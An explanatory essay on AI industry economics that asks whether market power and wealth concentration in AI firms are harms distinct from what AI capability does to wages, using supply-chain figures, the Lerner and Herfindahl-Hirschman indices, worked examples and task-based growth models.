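# Is the concentration of market power and wealth in AI companies a separate economic harm from what AI can do?

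## The claim and the economic terms it uses

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry disagree about its main economic danger. Some worry that the handful of companies that own and sell the technology could overcharge for it or keep rivals out. Others think that AI able to replace human work would push down wages and concentrate wealth no matter how many firms sold it.

The first group worries about market power, and the second about AI capability, which means what AI systems can do and at what cost, whoever owns them. Much of the confusion comes from the word "concentration", which both groups use. It can mean that a market has few sellers or that a few people hold a large share of a society's assets (wealth concentration), and either can exist without the other.

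### The AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is the series of companies that buy from one another to produce an AI service. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a company upstream of another when it supplies something the other needs for its AI work; the buyer is downstream. The main layers, starting furthest upstream, are chipmaking equipment, chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

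The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells them to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, which make AI chips largely to other companies' designs, above all Nvidia's. Nvidia sells the finished chips to server makers such as Dell, which build them into racks for data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main hardware segments as oligopolies, markets in which a few firms earn high margins and are protected by high barriers to entry.

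Cloud companies own data centres and rent out computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They charge by the chip-hour or negotiate contracts in which the customer commits to a minimum spend. Their customers include companies that train AI models. Companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available are called frontier developers. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have mostly rented their computing power.

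Developers charge businesses by the token (roughly a word) to query a model, or sell subscriptions to a finished product such as a chatbot. Application companies buy tokens and resell them inside tools for particular trades. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users of these models may pay the developer nothing, but they still have to pay for computers.

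So money enters at the downstream end, and much of it moves upstream. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from an audited OpenAI statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Anthropic's position was easier by mid-2026. Using the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion spent on computing. Anthropic has also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others, and 70 per cent of that amount is non-cancellable. Its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1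 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

The stages of this chain are not neatly separated. Google helps design its own chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, which economists call vertical integration. Companies also invest in businesses further down the chain. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, while OpenAI was buying Microsoft's computing. Cen and colleagues count circular flows of money like this among the possible signs of market concentration and anti-competitive behaviour, though they add that other circular flows show an industry able to sustain itself.

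### Market power and the Lerner index

Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing its customers to rivals. The usual yardstick is an index that the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $4 on the computing that produces them, the index is (10 − 4) / 10, or 0.6. A seller that charges exactly its marginal cost scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as the cost shrinks relative to the price.

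The index depends on how readily customers would leave if the price rose. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit has a Lerner index equal to 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. With an index of 0.6, our developer would lose about 1.7 per cent of its sales after such a rise. If rivals offered close substitutes and it stood to lose 5 per cent, the index would fall to 0.2 and its most profitable price would be $5. This is why it matters that Anthropic's customers are free to leave, although that freedom restrains prices only if they have a comparable alternative and can switch to it with little expense or effort.

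The index also depends on which company in the supply chain it measures, because one seller's margin is part of the next seller's cost. Suppose $2 of the developer's $4 cost is profit for the chip designer. A developer that sold at $4 would score 0, but its users would still pay twice what the service cost to produce. Measuring only the developer can therefore miss market power two steps up the supply chain.

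A bigger difficulty is that the Lerner index leaves out fixed costs such as training, which the developer pays for before the first sale and which does not grow with use. Say that training a model cost $3 billion and that customers buy 500 million units of a million tokens each, at $10 per unit. Revenue is $5 billion. Serving the customers costs $2 billion, or $4 per unit, and the remaining $3 billion only covers the training. The Lerner index is 0.6, but the profit is zero. If rivals had driven the price down to $4, the developer would never have recovered the $3 billion, and no company that foresaw this would have trained the model for profit.

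In an industry like this, the competitive level is closer to average cost, because a price equal to marginal cost would not recover the training cost. Average cost spreads the training cost over all the units sold and includes an ordinary return for investors. In the example, it is $10 before any return. If customers bought a billion units instead, it would drop to $7, and a price that stayed at $10 would start to look like market power. (Whether such cost structures push the industry toward a single seller is the separate question of natural monopoly.) The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, also found that a model typically stays among the best available for its price for only a few months, so a developer has little time to earn back the training cost.

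The two kinds of margin differ widely at Anthropic. In the June 2026 quarter, it earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so about 52 per cent of revenue was left after computing costs. Its operating margin, after salaries and all other costs, was 8 per cent, or $974 million (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Both figures count the training of new models as a cost. Serving customers must therefore account for only part of the computing costs, and a Lerner index based on that part alone would be above 0.5. For the third quarter, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent.

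Neither the Lerner index nor the 8 per cent operating margin is enough on its own to establish whether Anthropic has market power, although the first suggests that it does and the second that it doesn't. A firm with market power can still have a thin operating margin if it charges well above the competitive level and spends the proceeds competing to build the next model. Settling the question would require knowing the costs of each model over its whole life and how sales changed when its price changed.

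### Market concentration and the HHI

Data of that sort are hard to get, so competition authorities often start with market concentration, which is easier to observe. It is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales or capacity. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with four equal firms has an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500. A market with three firms holding 70, 20 and 10 per cent has an HHI of 4,900 + 400 + 100, or 5,400. The maximum is 10,000, when a single firm has the whole market.

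The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives the largest firm much more weight. In a market split 70-20-10, the index is 5,400, and the largest firm accounts for nine-tenths of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an equivalent number of equal firms, so this market has three sellers but is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equal firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this conversion to each layer of the AI supply chain.

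American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, according to *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's merger guidelines. A market split equally among five firms has an index of 2,000, and one split equally among six has an index of 1,667. A merger in a market above 1,800 is presumed illegal if it adds more than 100 points, but the companies may try to rebut that presumption, and they sometimes have a case. For example, if the two smaller firms in the 70-20-10 market merged, the index would rise by 400 to 5,800, yet the leader might face a stronger challenger.

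That possibility is one reason to treat concentration as a sign of market power and not as proof. Akimitsu summarises several others from a debate among economists in 2019. A firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper, which is how competition is supposed to work. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. For example, between 1990 and 2014, American product markets grew more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally. The OECD brief likewise says that whether concentration in AI causes a competition problem depends on how the firms in the market behave. Akimitsu thinks the index is more informative where buyers have no substitute for a step in the supply chain, as with ASML's machines. That seems right, although even there a high score shows only that the seller could do harm, not what it charges.

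### Four kinds of income

If a company charges far more than its costs, the money that reaches its staff and owners can be of four kinds, and the dispute over AI depends partly on which kind it is. Wages are pay for work. The ordinary return on capital is what investors must expect to earn, allowing for risk, before they will put money into this business rather than another. The other two kinds are rents, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use.

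Scarcity rent is the income, above costs and an ordinary return, that an owner earns because something is in short supply. Suppose $1.70 an hour covers the electricity, wear and ordinary return on an AI chip. Demand then jumps, and because new chips will take a year to arrive, the hire price rises to $3. Every owner now collects $1.30 an hour in scarcity rent, even one whose market share is too small to influence the price. Monopoly rent is income that a firm earns only because rivals cannot compete its price down. If one company owned all the chips and left a tenth of them idle to push the price from $3 to $4, the extra dollar would be monopoly rent.

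Imagining the same stock of chips divided among a hundred competing owners shows the difference between the two rents. The owners would put the idle chips back into use and the extra dollar would disappear, but the $1.30 would remain until someone built more chips. Breaking up companies therefore doesn't reduce scarcity rent, unless one of them was causing the scarcity by holding back production.

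Profit in company accounts combines the ordinary return with both rents, and pay for a few sought-after researchers probably includes some scarcity rent too. Economists have tried to separate these parts for whole countries. Akimitsu recounts that Simcha Barkai found in 2020 that the shares of American income going to labour and to the ordinary return on capital had both fallen, while the remainder, pure profit, had risen. If machines were merely replacing workers, one would expect capital's share to rise as labour's fell, so the pattern suggests higher markups. But the economist Chad Syverson has warned that markup estimates based on company accounts rest on strong assumptions. Those assumptions tend to be harder to defend for a young industry whose main assets are software and expected growth.

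### Wealth without market power, and the reverse

Wealth can concentrate even where nobody has power over prices. If the world's data centres earned $500 billion a year in ordinary returns, an investor who owned 2 per cent of the total would receive $10 billion a year. If thousands of firms competed to run those data centres, she would still have to accept the market price.

Conversely, a company can have market power without concentrating wealth. For example, it could be the only seller of an essential AI service and charge customers a total of $10 billion a year more than the competitive price. If its sole shareholder were a public pension fund with 50 million members of similar means, each member would gain $200 a year and nobody would become rich. Customers would still be overcharged, and some who would have paid the competitive price would go without the service.

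People who argue about AI companies often conflate the claims that the companies have market power, that they seek it, and that AI is making a few people very rich. Evidence for one of these claims is frequently weak evidence for another.

Whether AI firms have market power depends on prices, costs and customers' alternatives. The OECD's index of model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. This suggests that developers cannot hold prices up, but does not prove it, because costs may have fallen faster. If the price of a service drops from $100 to $20 while its marginal cost drops from $50 to $5, the Lerner index rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

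The claim that AI firms seek market power is about their conduct, such as signing exclusive contracts or buying rivals. These efforts can fail. A company that masters something very hard can also end up with market power it did little to pursue. Carpinelli and colleagues trace the strong position of the leading chip manufacturers to factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and to know-how that others struggle to copy.

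The claim about wealth concerns who owns the shares and what they are worth, and it could be true even in a perfectly competitive industry. A new AI billionaire is itself evidence for it. To count that fortune as evidence of market power too, one would have to show that much of it came from monopoly rent or from investors' expectation of future monopoly rent.

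## What would make it a separate harm

Whether market power in AI does damage of its own depends on what it is compared with. The natural comparison is a hypothetical competitive case, in which many rival firms sell the same AI at cost. A capability harm is a loss that AI would cause even in that case. A market-power harm is any further loss that arises because sellers can charge more than cost or shut out rivals.

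The two harms could be separate in three senses. They are separate in cause if either can occur without the other, and separate in kind if different people lose different things. They are separate in remedy if a policy that fixes one doesn't fix the other.

### A $30 task

Suppose a business pays a worker $30 to translate a page of a contract, and the worker's next-best job would pay $15 for the same time. Then an AI system becomes available that does the task equally well for $3.

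If many firms sell the AI, competition pushes its price down to $3 and the business saves $27. The worker, who cannot live on $3 a page, takes the other job and loses $15. Together, the business and the worker are $12 better off, because $3 of computing frees up time worth $15 elsewhere.

Now suppose one firm owns the AI. The firm would like to charge $29, but the worker would rather translate the page for $16 than take the other job for $15. The worker can undercut the AI at any price above $15, so the monopolist charges just under $15, which the table rounds up to $15.

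| | AI sold at cost | AI sold by a monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $3 | $15 |
| Buyer | +$27 | +$15 |
| Owner of the AI | $0 | +$12 |
| Worker | −$15 | −$15 |
| Total | +$12 | +$12 |

Market power has moved $12 from the buyer to the owner without affecting the worker. In this example the harms differ in kind, but in real life the same person can suffer both, since a displaced translator also buys things from businesses that use AI.

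The two losses also have different baselines. The worker is worse off than before the AI existed, while the buyer is better off than before in both columns and has lost $12 only compared with the competitive case. It seems too lenient to count as harm only what leaves people worse off than they used to be. By that standard, the monopolist harmed nobody, and the only maker of a new vaccine could charge whatever it liked without harming anyone.

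As for remedies, a price cap of $3 would return $12 to the buyer and nothing to the worker. A $15 benefit would restore the worker's income and leave the price alone. (A tax on the monopolist's profit could not fund all of it, because the profit is only $12.)

Retraining can reduce the capability harm while increasing the market-power harm. If a training scheme raises the pay in the worker's next-best job to $20, the worker's loss shrinks to $10. But the monopolist can now charge almost $20 before the worker undercuts it, so the buyer's saving falls from $15 to $10. With competition, the buyer would have saved the full $27. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) finds a similar link in a formal model, where an AI monopolist typically charges as much as displaced workers' alternatives allow.

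The two harms in this example always add up to $27. If the next-best job pays *w* dollars, with *w* between 3 and 30, the worker loses 30 − *w* and the monopolist's markup is *w* − 3. At $28, the worker loses $2 and the markup is $25; at $5, those amounts are reversed. If AI became good at many jobs at once and workers had few alternatives, the capability harm would grow and the monopolist's markup would shrink, because desperate workers would compete with it for less pay. This doesn't hold for tasks that no human can do at any wage, where only the buyer's willingness to pay limits the price.

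### What the example leaves out

The total is the same in both columns because the only buyer was already paying $30. A second buyer who values a translated page at $10 would gain $7 if the price were $3. At $15, this buyer would go without, and nobody would get the $7. With AI, losses like this could be large, because many uses of cheap translation or legal advice are ones nobody ever hired a human for.

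Some of those missing buyers would have been new firms. A start-up that plans to translate restaurant menus for $8 a page can work if the AI costs $3 a page, but it never opens if the AI costs $15.

The effect on innovation could go either way. A firm without rivals has less reason to improve its product, but some of the $12 might pay for training the next model, since the $3 covers only the cost of running the AI. The owner can also spend part of the $12 on lobbying. If businesses buy the task a billion times a year, the owner collects $12 billion, while each buyer loses too little on each page to organise against it.

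Even the claim that the worker loses the same amount either way depends on every worker having the same alternatives. Suppose half of them could earn $15 elsewhere and half only $8. A monopolist earns more by charging just under $15 and taking half the work (a $12 markup on half the pages) than by charging just under $8 and taking all of it (a $5 markup on every page). So the workers with poor alternatives keep their jobs at about $15 a page, instead of dropping to $8 as they would under competition. Market power reduces their loss from $22 to $15, at the buyers' expense. This is the standard result when a technology displaces a particular group, although Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions in which more expensive AI hurts displaced workers a second time.

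### Four test cases

A monopoly on AI can harm customers through high prices even if the AI is too weak to replace any workers. Suppose the only AI on sale can't do anyone's job but saves an accountant an hour a week, worth $40. It costs $2 a week to run, and the seller charges $35. Nobody loses work, but each customer pays $33 more than they would if competition pushed the price down to the running cost. The AI's weakness limits the harm, because no one will pay more than $40 for it.

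Brennan, Kak and West (2025) see more harm than that in weak AI. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, they argue that the industry's current course will disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Much of the damage they describe falls on people who bought nothing, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects. That harm is real, but it is not a market-power harm in the sense used here, because it could happen even if fifty vendors competed to sell employers the same faulty system. They also wrote that no profitable use of AI was on the horizon, but a year later Anthropic was making an operating profit.

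Mediocre AI can also put people out of work. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "so-so automation" in a passage from their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, quoted in Joshua Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* If the AI in the example cost $14 to run instead of $3, the worker would still lose $15 in the competitive case, but the total gain would be only $1, which is the most a monopolist could take.

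The left-hand column of the table shows labour-replacing AI sold at cost, where the worker loses $15 and nobody has market power. Wealth could concentrate there too. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that once machines can fully replace labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, even without a monopoly. The effect on inequality depends on how much of the economy's income the asset generates. Two firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, with almost no effect on inequality, because carrots generate so little of the national income. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes a loss to workers that can occur even if AI does not do their jobs. Data centres employ few people relative to the money invested in them, so demand for labour falls when they draw investment away from factories and housing.

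A publicly owned monopoly has market power but creates no private fortune. If a state agency were the only seller and charged just under $15, its $12 profit would go to the treasury. The worker would still lose $15, the first buyer would still pay five times the cost, and the second buyer would still go without. If the agency gave its whole profit to the worker, the worker would still be $3 short. It could charge $3 instead, but then it would have no profit to give.

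Public ownership might also make the political problem worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, would have little incentive to keep those citizens represented. A state that owned the only AI company would be an extreme version of this.

The remaining case is a private firm that is the only seller but still charges $3, perhaps on principle or for fear of regulators. The buyer saves $27 and the worker loses $15, as in the competitive case. Customers might still suffer a little, because a business may hesitate to dismiss its translators and rebuild itself around the AI if the price could later rise to $15. But most of the harm from the firm's market power is still only a risk.

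The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly complained in a 2017 BuzzFeed essay that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny because they dominated their markets without raising prices. Gans replied in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Digitopoly, 2017) that the companies did meet the usual criteria for monopoly in at least some of their markets, and that regulators' scrutiny was already restraining them.

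### Are fears of AI really fears of corporate power?

Chiang's best-known remark on the subject is broader. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which the blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes at length, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Spelled out, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most of what people fear from AI is losing their work and having harder lives.
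2. AI does not do this to anyone by itself. Companies do it when they use AI to cut costs by cutting staff.
3. In a society with strong protections, people would have much less to fear from the same AI.
4. So the fears are mostly about the economic system and how it uses AI.

To support the third step, Chiang imagined a whole world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

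As it stands, this argument is about capitalism, not corporate power. A company can lay people off without having market power. Competition probably increases the pressure to do so, because a firm that kept paying $30 a page would lose its customers to firms paying $3. Blaming corporate power requires the further claim that large companies have real discretion over which AI they build and how they use it.

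Acemoglu and Johnson supply that premise in *Power and Progress*. They hold that technology has no preordained direction, and that it has increased inequality largely because of choices by companies and other powerful actors. In *It’s time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, they write that automation is "not harmful in and of itself". They blame concentrated corporate power for limiting how widely people share the gains and, worse, for steering technology too far towards automation and surveillance. Technology could instead make workers more productive or give them new tasks, but they think this is less likely while a few firms dominate. Brennan and colleagues likewise want people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

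Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, give a medical example. An AI assistant could give doctors more time with each patient, or the managers of a practice could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. Schneier and Sanders say that market incentives, not the technology, determine which happens. But the second option is possible only if the AI is good enough for one doctor to do the work of five. And if a competing practice has already done this and cut its fees, the managers may not be able to afford to give doctors more time with each patient.

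Businesses often say that competition forces them to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that countries where labour has more power made different choices and still have companies that compete globally. That is decent evidence that firms had some discretion over past technologies, but weaker evidence that they would have it over AI that does a whole job for a tenth of the cost, because refusing to use it would be much more expensive.

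The Danish thought experiment is persuasive, but it supports treating the two harms as separate more than treating them as one. A generous benefit would replace the translator's $15 without lowering the monopolist's price, while antitrust enforcement would lower the price without replacing the $15. Chiang is describing a remedy for capability harm. Noahpinion's *Book review* describes *Power and Progress* as combining distrust of technology companies with anxiety about automation. These two concerns fit together well, but someone could accept either without the other.

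Chiang's 2017 essay was about a different fear, that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. He suggested that Silicon Valley imagines such a machine as ruthless because its own companies behave that way. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that this resemblance is no evidence about the danger. Calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole has no bearing on whether black holes exist. The same reasoning applies to the economic fear. Companies already lay people off to save money, but it does not follow that an AI able to replace nearly everyone would be more of the same.

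### The view that capability creates the power

By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served ordinary people tolerably well because they needed people's work. Workers could strike, and states relied on taxing their wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, economies and governments will depend on people less. This can happen without any company seeking power, because a firm that insists on human staff and close human oversight loses business to firms that don't. If they are right, breaking up the AI companies might not help much, and fiercer competition could speed up the process.

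If they are right, Denmark is in trouble too, because its welfare state developed when the country needed its people's labour and might not survive without that need. This is conjecture, and pensioners in many democracies receive generous state support long after they stop working, because they vote. But no democracy has tried to support most of its adults this way.

Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* recalls an older version of the idea, which concerns tools in general. The theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a certain political arrangement from those that merely favour one. Winner thought the atom bomb required a rigid chain of command. The mechanical tomato harvester, which the University of California developed in the 1950s, merely favoured an arrangement, because only growers with plenty of capital could afford one and the others could not compete.

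AI looks more like the harvester, at least in economic matters. But the harvester favoured big growers mainly because of its price, not how well it picked tomatoes. If small farmers could have rented one cheaply by the hour, it would have put pickers out of work without driving those farmers out of business. So even here, the loss to workers is separate from the advantage to large owners.

Limits on what AI may do can add to market power. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) discusses Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI systems to safe domains. Acemoglu proposes this because he thinks their training gives them distorted aims. Gans objects that confining them would leave experimentation to a few.

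### Causes that multiply

A more technical objection to this accounting is that the monopolist's $12 depends on both an AI that is cheaper than the worker and a lack of rivals. If either were missing, the whole $12 would disappear. Each cause therefore counts as responsible for 100 per cent of it, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

Epidemiologists regularly deal with overlapping causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that smoking accounts for 39.1 per cent of deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide, alcohol for 31.8 per cent and three other risks for smaller shares. The five shares add up to 115.8 per cent, partly because a death that required both smoking and drinking counts under each. *Educational note* describes a model from 1976 in which such "component causes" produce a disease only in combination. The cancer paper handles the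 overlap by counting combinations separately. It assigns 41.9 per cent of deaths to the five risks acting singly, about 33 per cent to combinations of them and 25.4 per cent to everything else.

One can do the same with the $30 task. Capability alone accounts for the worker's $15, which is the same with or without a monopoly. The $12 overcharge requires both capability and market power. Market power alone accounts for neither amount, because a monopoly could not profitably take the job if its AI cost more to run than the worker would accept. The objection is therefore right about the $12 overcharge but has no bearing on the worker's $15.

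A government also does not need to assign each cause a share of the blame. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* points out that researchers sometimes use such percentages only to summarise what they know about causes, without planning an intervention. A government that is considering an intervention wants to know what would change if it removed one cause and kept the other. Ending the monopoly would give the buyer $12. Banning the AI would give the worker back $15, and cost the buyer $15 and the owner $12. These figures are useful even though they are not shares of a single total.

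Effects that build up over time are harder to assess. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right that dominant firms steered research towards replacing workers, a more competitive industry would have built different AI, and some of the worker's $15 is the result of market power. The competitive case does not capture this, because it keeps the AI the same and changes only who sells it. Testing for this would require comparing what dominant developers and their smaller rivals build, though both have a strong reason to offer a $3 replacement for $30 of labour.

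## What AI does to wages and ownership when it is sold at cost

When many rival firms sell the same AI at cost (including an ordinary return for investors), none of them can overcharge. Workers can still lose, because a machine that does a task limits what anyone will pay a person to do it.

If a bookkeeper checks 20 invoices an hour and AI can check one for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay her more than $10 an hour. If the cost of AI drops to 10 cents an invoice, that limit drops to $2. She won't work for that, so she moves to a job where the limit is higher or where AI can't compete. If AI could do everything she can do, her hourly wage would be the highest of these limits, which is the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of the work she is relatively best at. That could be a comfortable income if AI were expensive to run, but the cheaper AI became, the closer her wage would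 fall to a pittance.

Other forces push wages up. Cheaper bookkeeping leaves customers with more money to spend on other things, some of which people make. New kinds of work appear. When AI can do only part of a job, cheap AI can make the human part more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into the remaining jobs, and in Athey and Scott Morton's model this lowers pay in sectors that don't use the AI.

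### Displacement and productivity

The standard way to weigh these forces is a task-based model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. In the simplest version, every task absorbs the same fixed share of spending. Workers' share of income then equals the share of tasks they perform, so:

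average wage = share of tasks done by people × output per worker

Suppose there are ten tasks, people do eight of them, and output per worker is $100 a day. The average wage is $80. AI then takes over two more tasks. If output stayed the same, this displacement effect would cut the average wage to $60, because the same number of workers would share the income from six tasks instead of eight.

The productivity effect is the rise in output that comes from doing the two tasks more cheaply and using the freed workers elsewhere. If output per worker rises to $110, the wage is $66 and workers are worse off than before. They break even at about $133, and at $150 the wage is $90 and they are better off. New tasks can also raise wages. If customers shifted their spending from one of the automated tasks to a new task done by people, people would be doing seven tasks in ten, and the wage at $110 of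 output per worker would be $77 instead of $66.

How much output rises depends partly on how much cheaper the AI is than the people it replaces, which is why Acemoglu worries about mediocre automation. It also depends on whether machines are scarce. Firms adopt AI only where it costs less than people. If anyone can build more machines at the same cost as before, competition limits the machines' owners to an ordinary return and lowers prices, so all of the saving goes to workers. In the example, output per worker would then be at least $133 and the average wage at least $80.

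So in a competitive economy of this kind, the average wage falls only if something other than labour is scarce and its owners receive the gain. This result applies only to the average because the model treats workers as interchangeable. A translator with no other skill to sell can lose badly while pay generally rises, as in the $30 task.

### When workers lose as a group

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from a harsher assumption, that a machine can replace a person in any job. They write output as *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Adding *H* and *M* makes them perfect substitutes. The model also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles output.

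Under these assumptions, each extra unit of machine labour lowers the human wage and raises the return on capital. For a small increase in machine labour, existing labour loses exactly as much as the owners of capital gain. The table gives an invented example with 100 people, in which output is proportional to the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*). The second column adds machines that can do the work of 300 people. In the third, the economy has also quadrupled its stock of everything else that workers use, such as offices and vehicles.

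| | Before | Machine workers arrive | Other capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10m | $20m | $40m |
| Paid to machine labour | $0 | $7.5m | $15m |
| Paid to other capital | $5m | $10m | $20m |
| Paid to people | $5m | $2.5m | $5m |
| Wage per person | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| People's share of income | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In the second column, output doubles while wages halve. In the third, wages recover completely, but people's share of income does not. Korinek and Stiglitz say this outcome "would not be too bad for workers" if workers care about their absolute income rather than how it compares with other people's.

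The recovery requires capital that people can reproduce. If the economy runs short of land or another resource that nobody can make more of, it never reaches the outcome in the third column. Wages stay low, and whoever owns the scarce resource gets the gains. Chips and electricity are an intermediate case, because their owners collect scarcity rent only until someone builds new factories or power plants. Korinek and Stiglitz cite an estimate that other capital may take decades to adjust after a major labour-saving technology, so even a temporary loss could last most of a career.

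Scarcity can also hurt workers as consumers. Much of the optimistic case for AI depends on prices falling faster than pay. If a worker's pay falls by 10 per cent and prices fall by 20 per cent, the worker can buy 12.5 per cent more. But AI is unlikely to cut the price of a flat near the city centre. Korinek and Stiglitz describe rich landowners taking the best locations while workers move to the edge of town and commute for longer. Athey and Scott Morton argue that if AI raises national income, people will also spend more on services that the country can't import, which will raise the relative prices of those services.

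Everyone can lose if markets work badly enough. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of American farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods lowered food prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, where the new jobs were supposed to be. They could also no longer afford what city workers made, so both groups suffered. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression, not the accepted one. Still, a translator displaced by AI who can't afford to retrain is in much the same position.

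### Can capital take nearly all income?

Labour's share could fall below the table's 12.5 per cent. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) presents a model in which "capital eventually gets virtually all the cake", although the amount left for labour keeps growing very fast.

That result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative price changes. As capital accumulates, its share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. In the usual formula, an elasticity of 2 raises capital's share to 87 per cent, while output per worker grows to 21 times its original level and wages to 4.6 times theirs. With an elasticity of 0.5, capital's share drops below 1 per cent.

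Historically, the elasticity seems to have been below 1. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this for the United States. As they explain it, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They expect advanced AI and robots to raise the elasticity above 1, because robots can use tools without a person.

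Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* lists six economic models, including Nordhaus's and Acemoglu and Restrepo's, in which labour's share of income approaches zero once machines can do more or less everything. Their agreement is less impressive given that the result requires so much automation.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks Trammell and Patel jump to that endpoint too quickly. In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he accepts that AI could push capital's share up to 60 or 70 per cent, but argues that 100 per cent is much harder to reach. If workers remain at all useful, reaching it requires capital to keep accumulating for ever, so the return on each additional machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand. Fast progress makes this harder, because each year's chips make the previous year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent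 of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, new hardware must yield more than 33 per cent a year, however much of it already exists.

This is a good argument against a labour share of zero, but it offers little reassurance about inequality. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. If it reached 80 per cent, people who live on wages would share a fifth of the economy's income. Albrecht also says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the wage would instead equal the price of machine labour, which is low only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

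The strongest reason for optimism is that some essential steps may still need people. Suppose a medical scan takes $50 of machine time and $50 of a nurse's time. If the machine time drops to $1, the scan costs $51, and the nurse's share of the price rises from 50 to 98 per cent. Trammell and Patel agree that if work like this remains a bottleneck, labour's share of income could increase. But as the last human step becomes more valuable, a developer stands to gain more by automating it.

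People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it, as they do for live music. If the owners of capital spent a fifth of all income on such services, workers would receive at least that fifth. If total income grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 55 to 20 per cent, workers would still earn 3.6 times as much as before. But this depends on the owners spending that much, and very rich people save a lot of their money.

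### How ownership concentrates without a monopoly

How much a high capital share would increase inequality depends on how evenly capital is owned. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the American figure as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would therefore rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

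But some kinds of wealth would earn higher returns than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making or running AI. Company shares should do much better, but they are more unequally held, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

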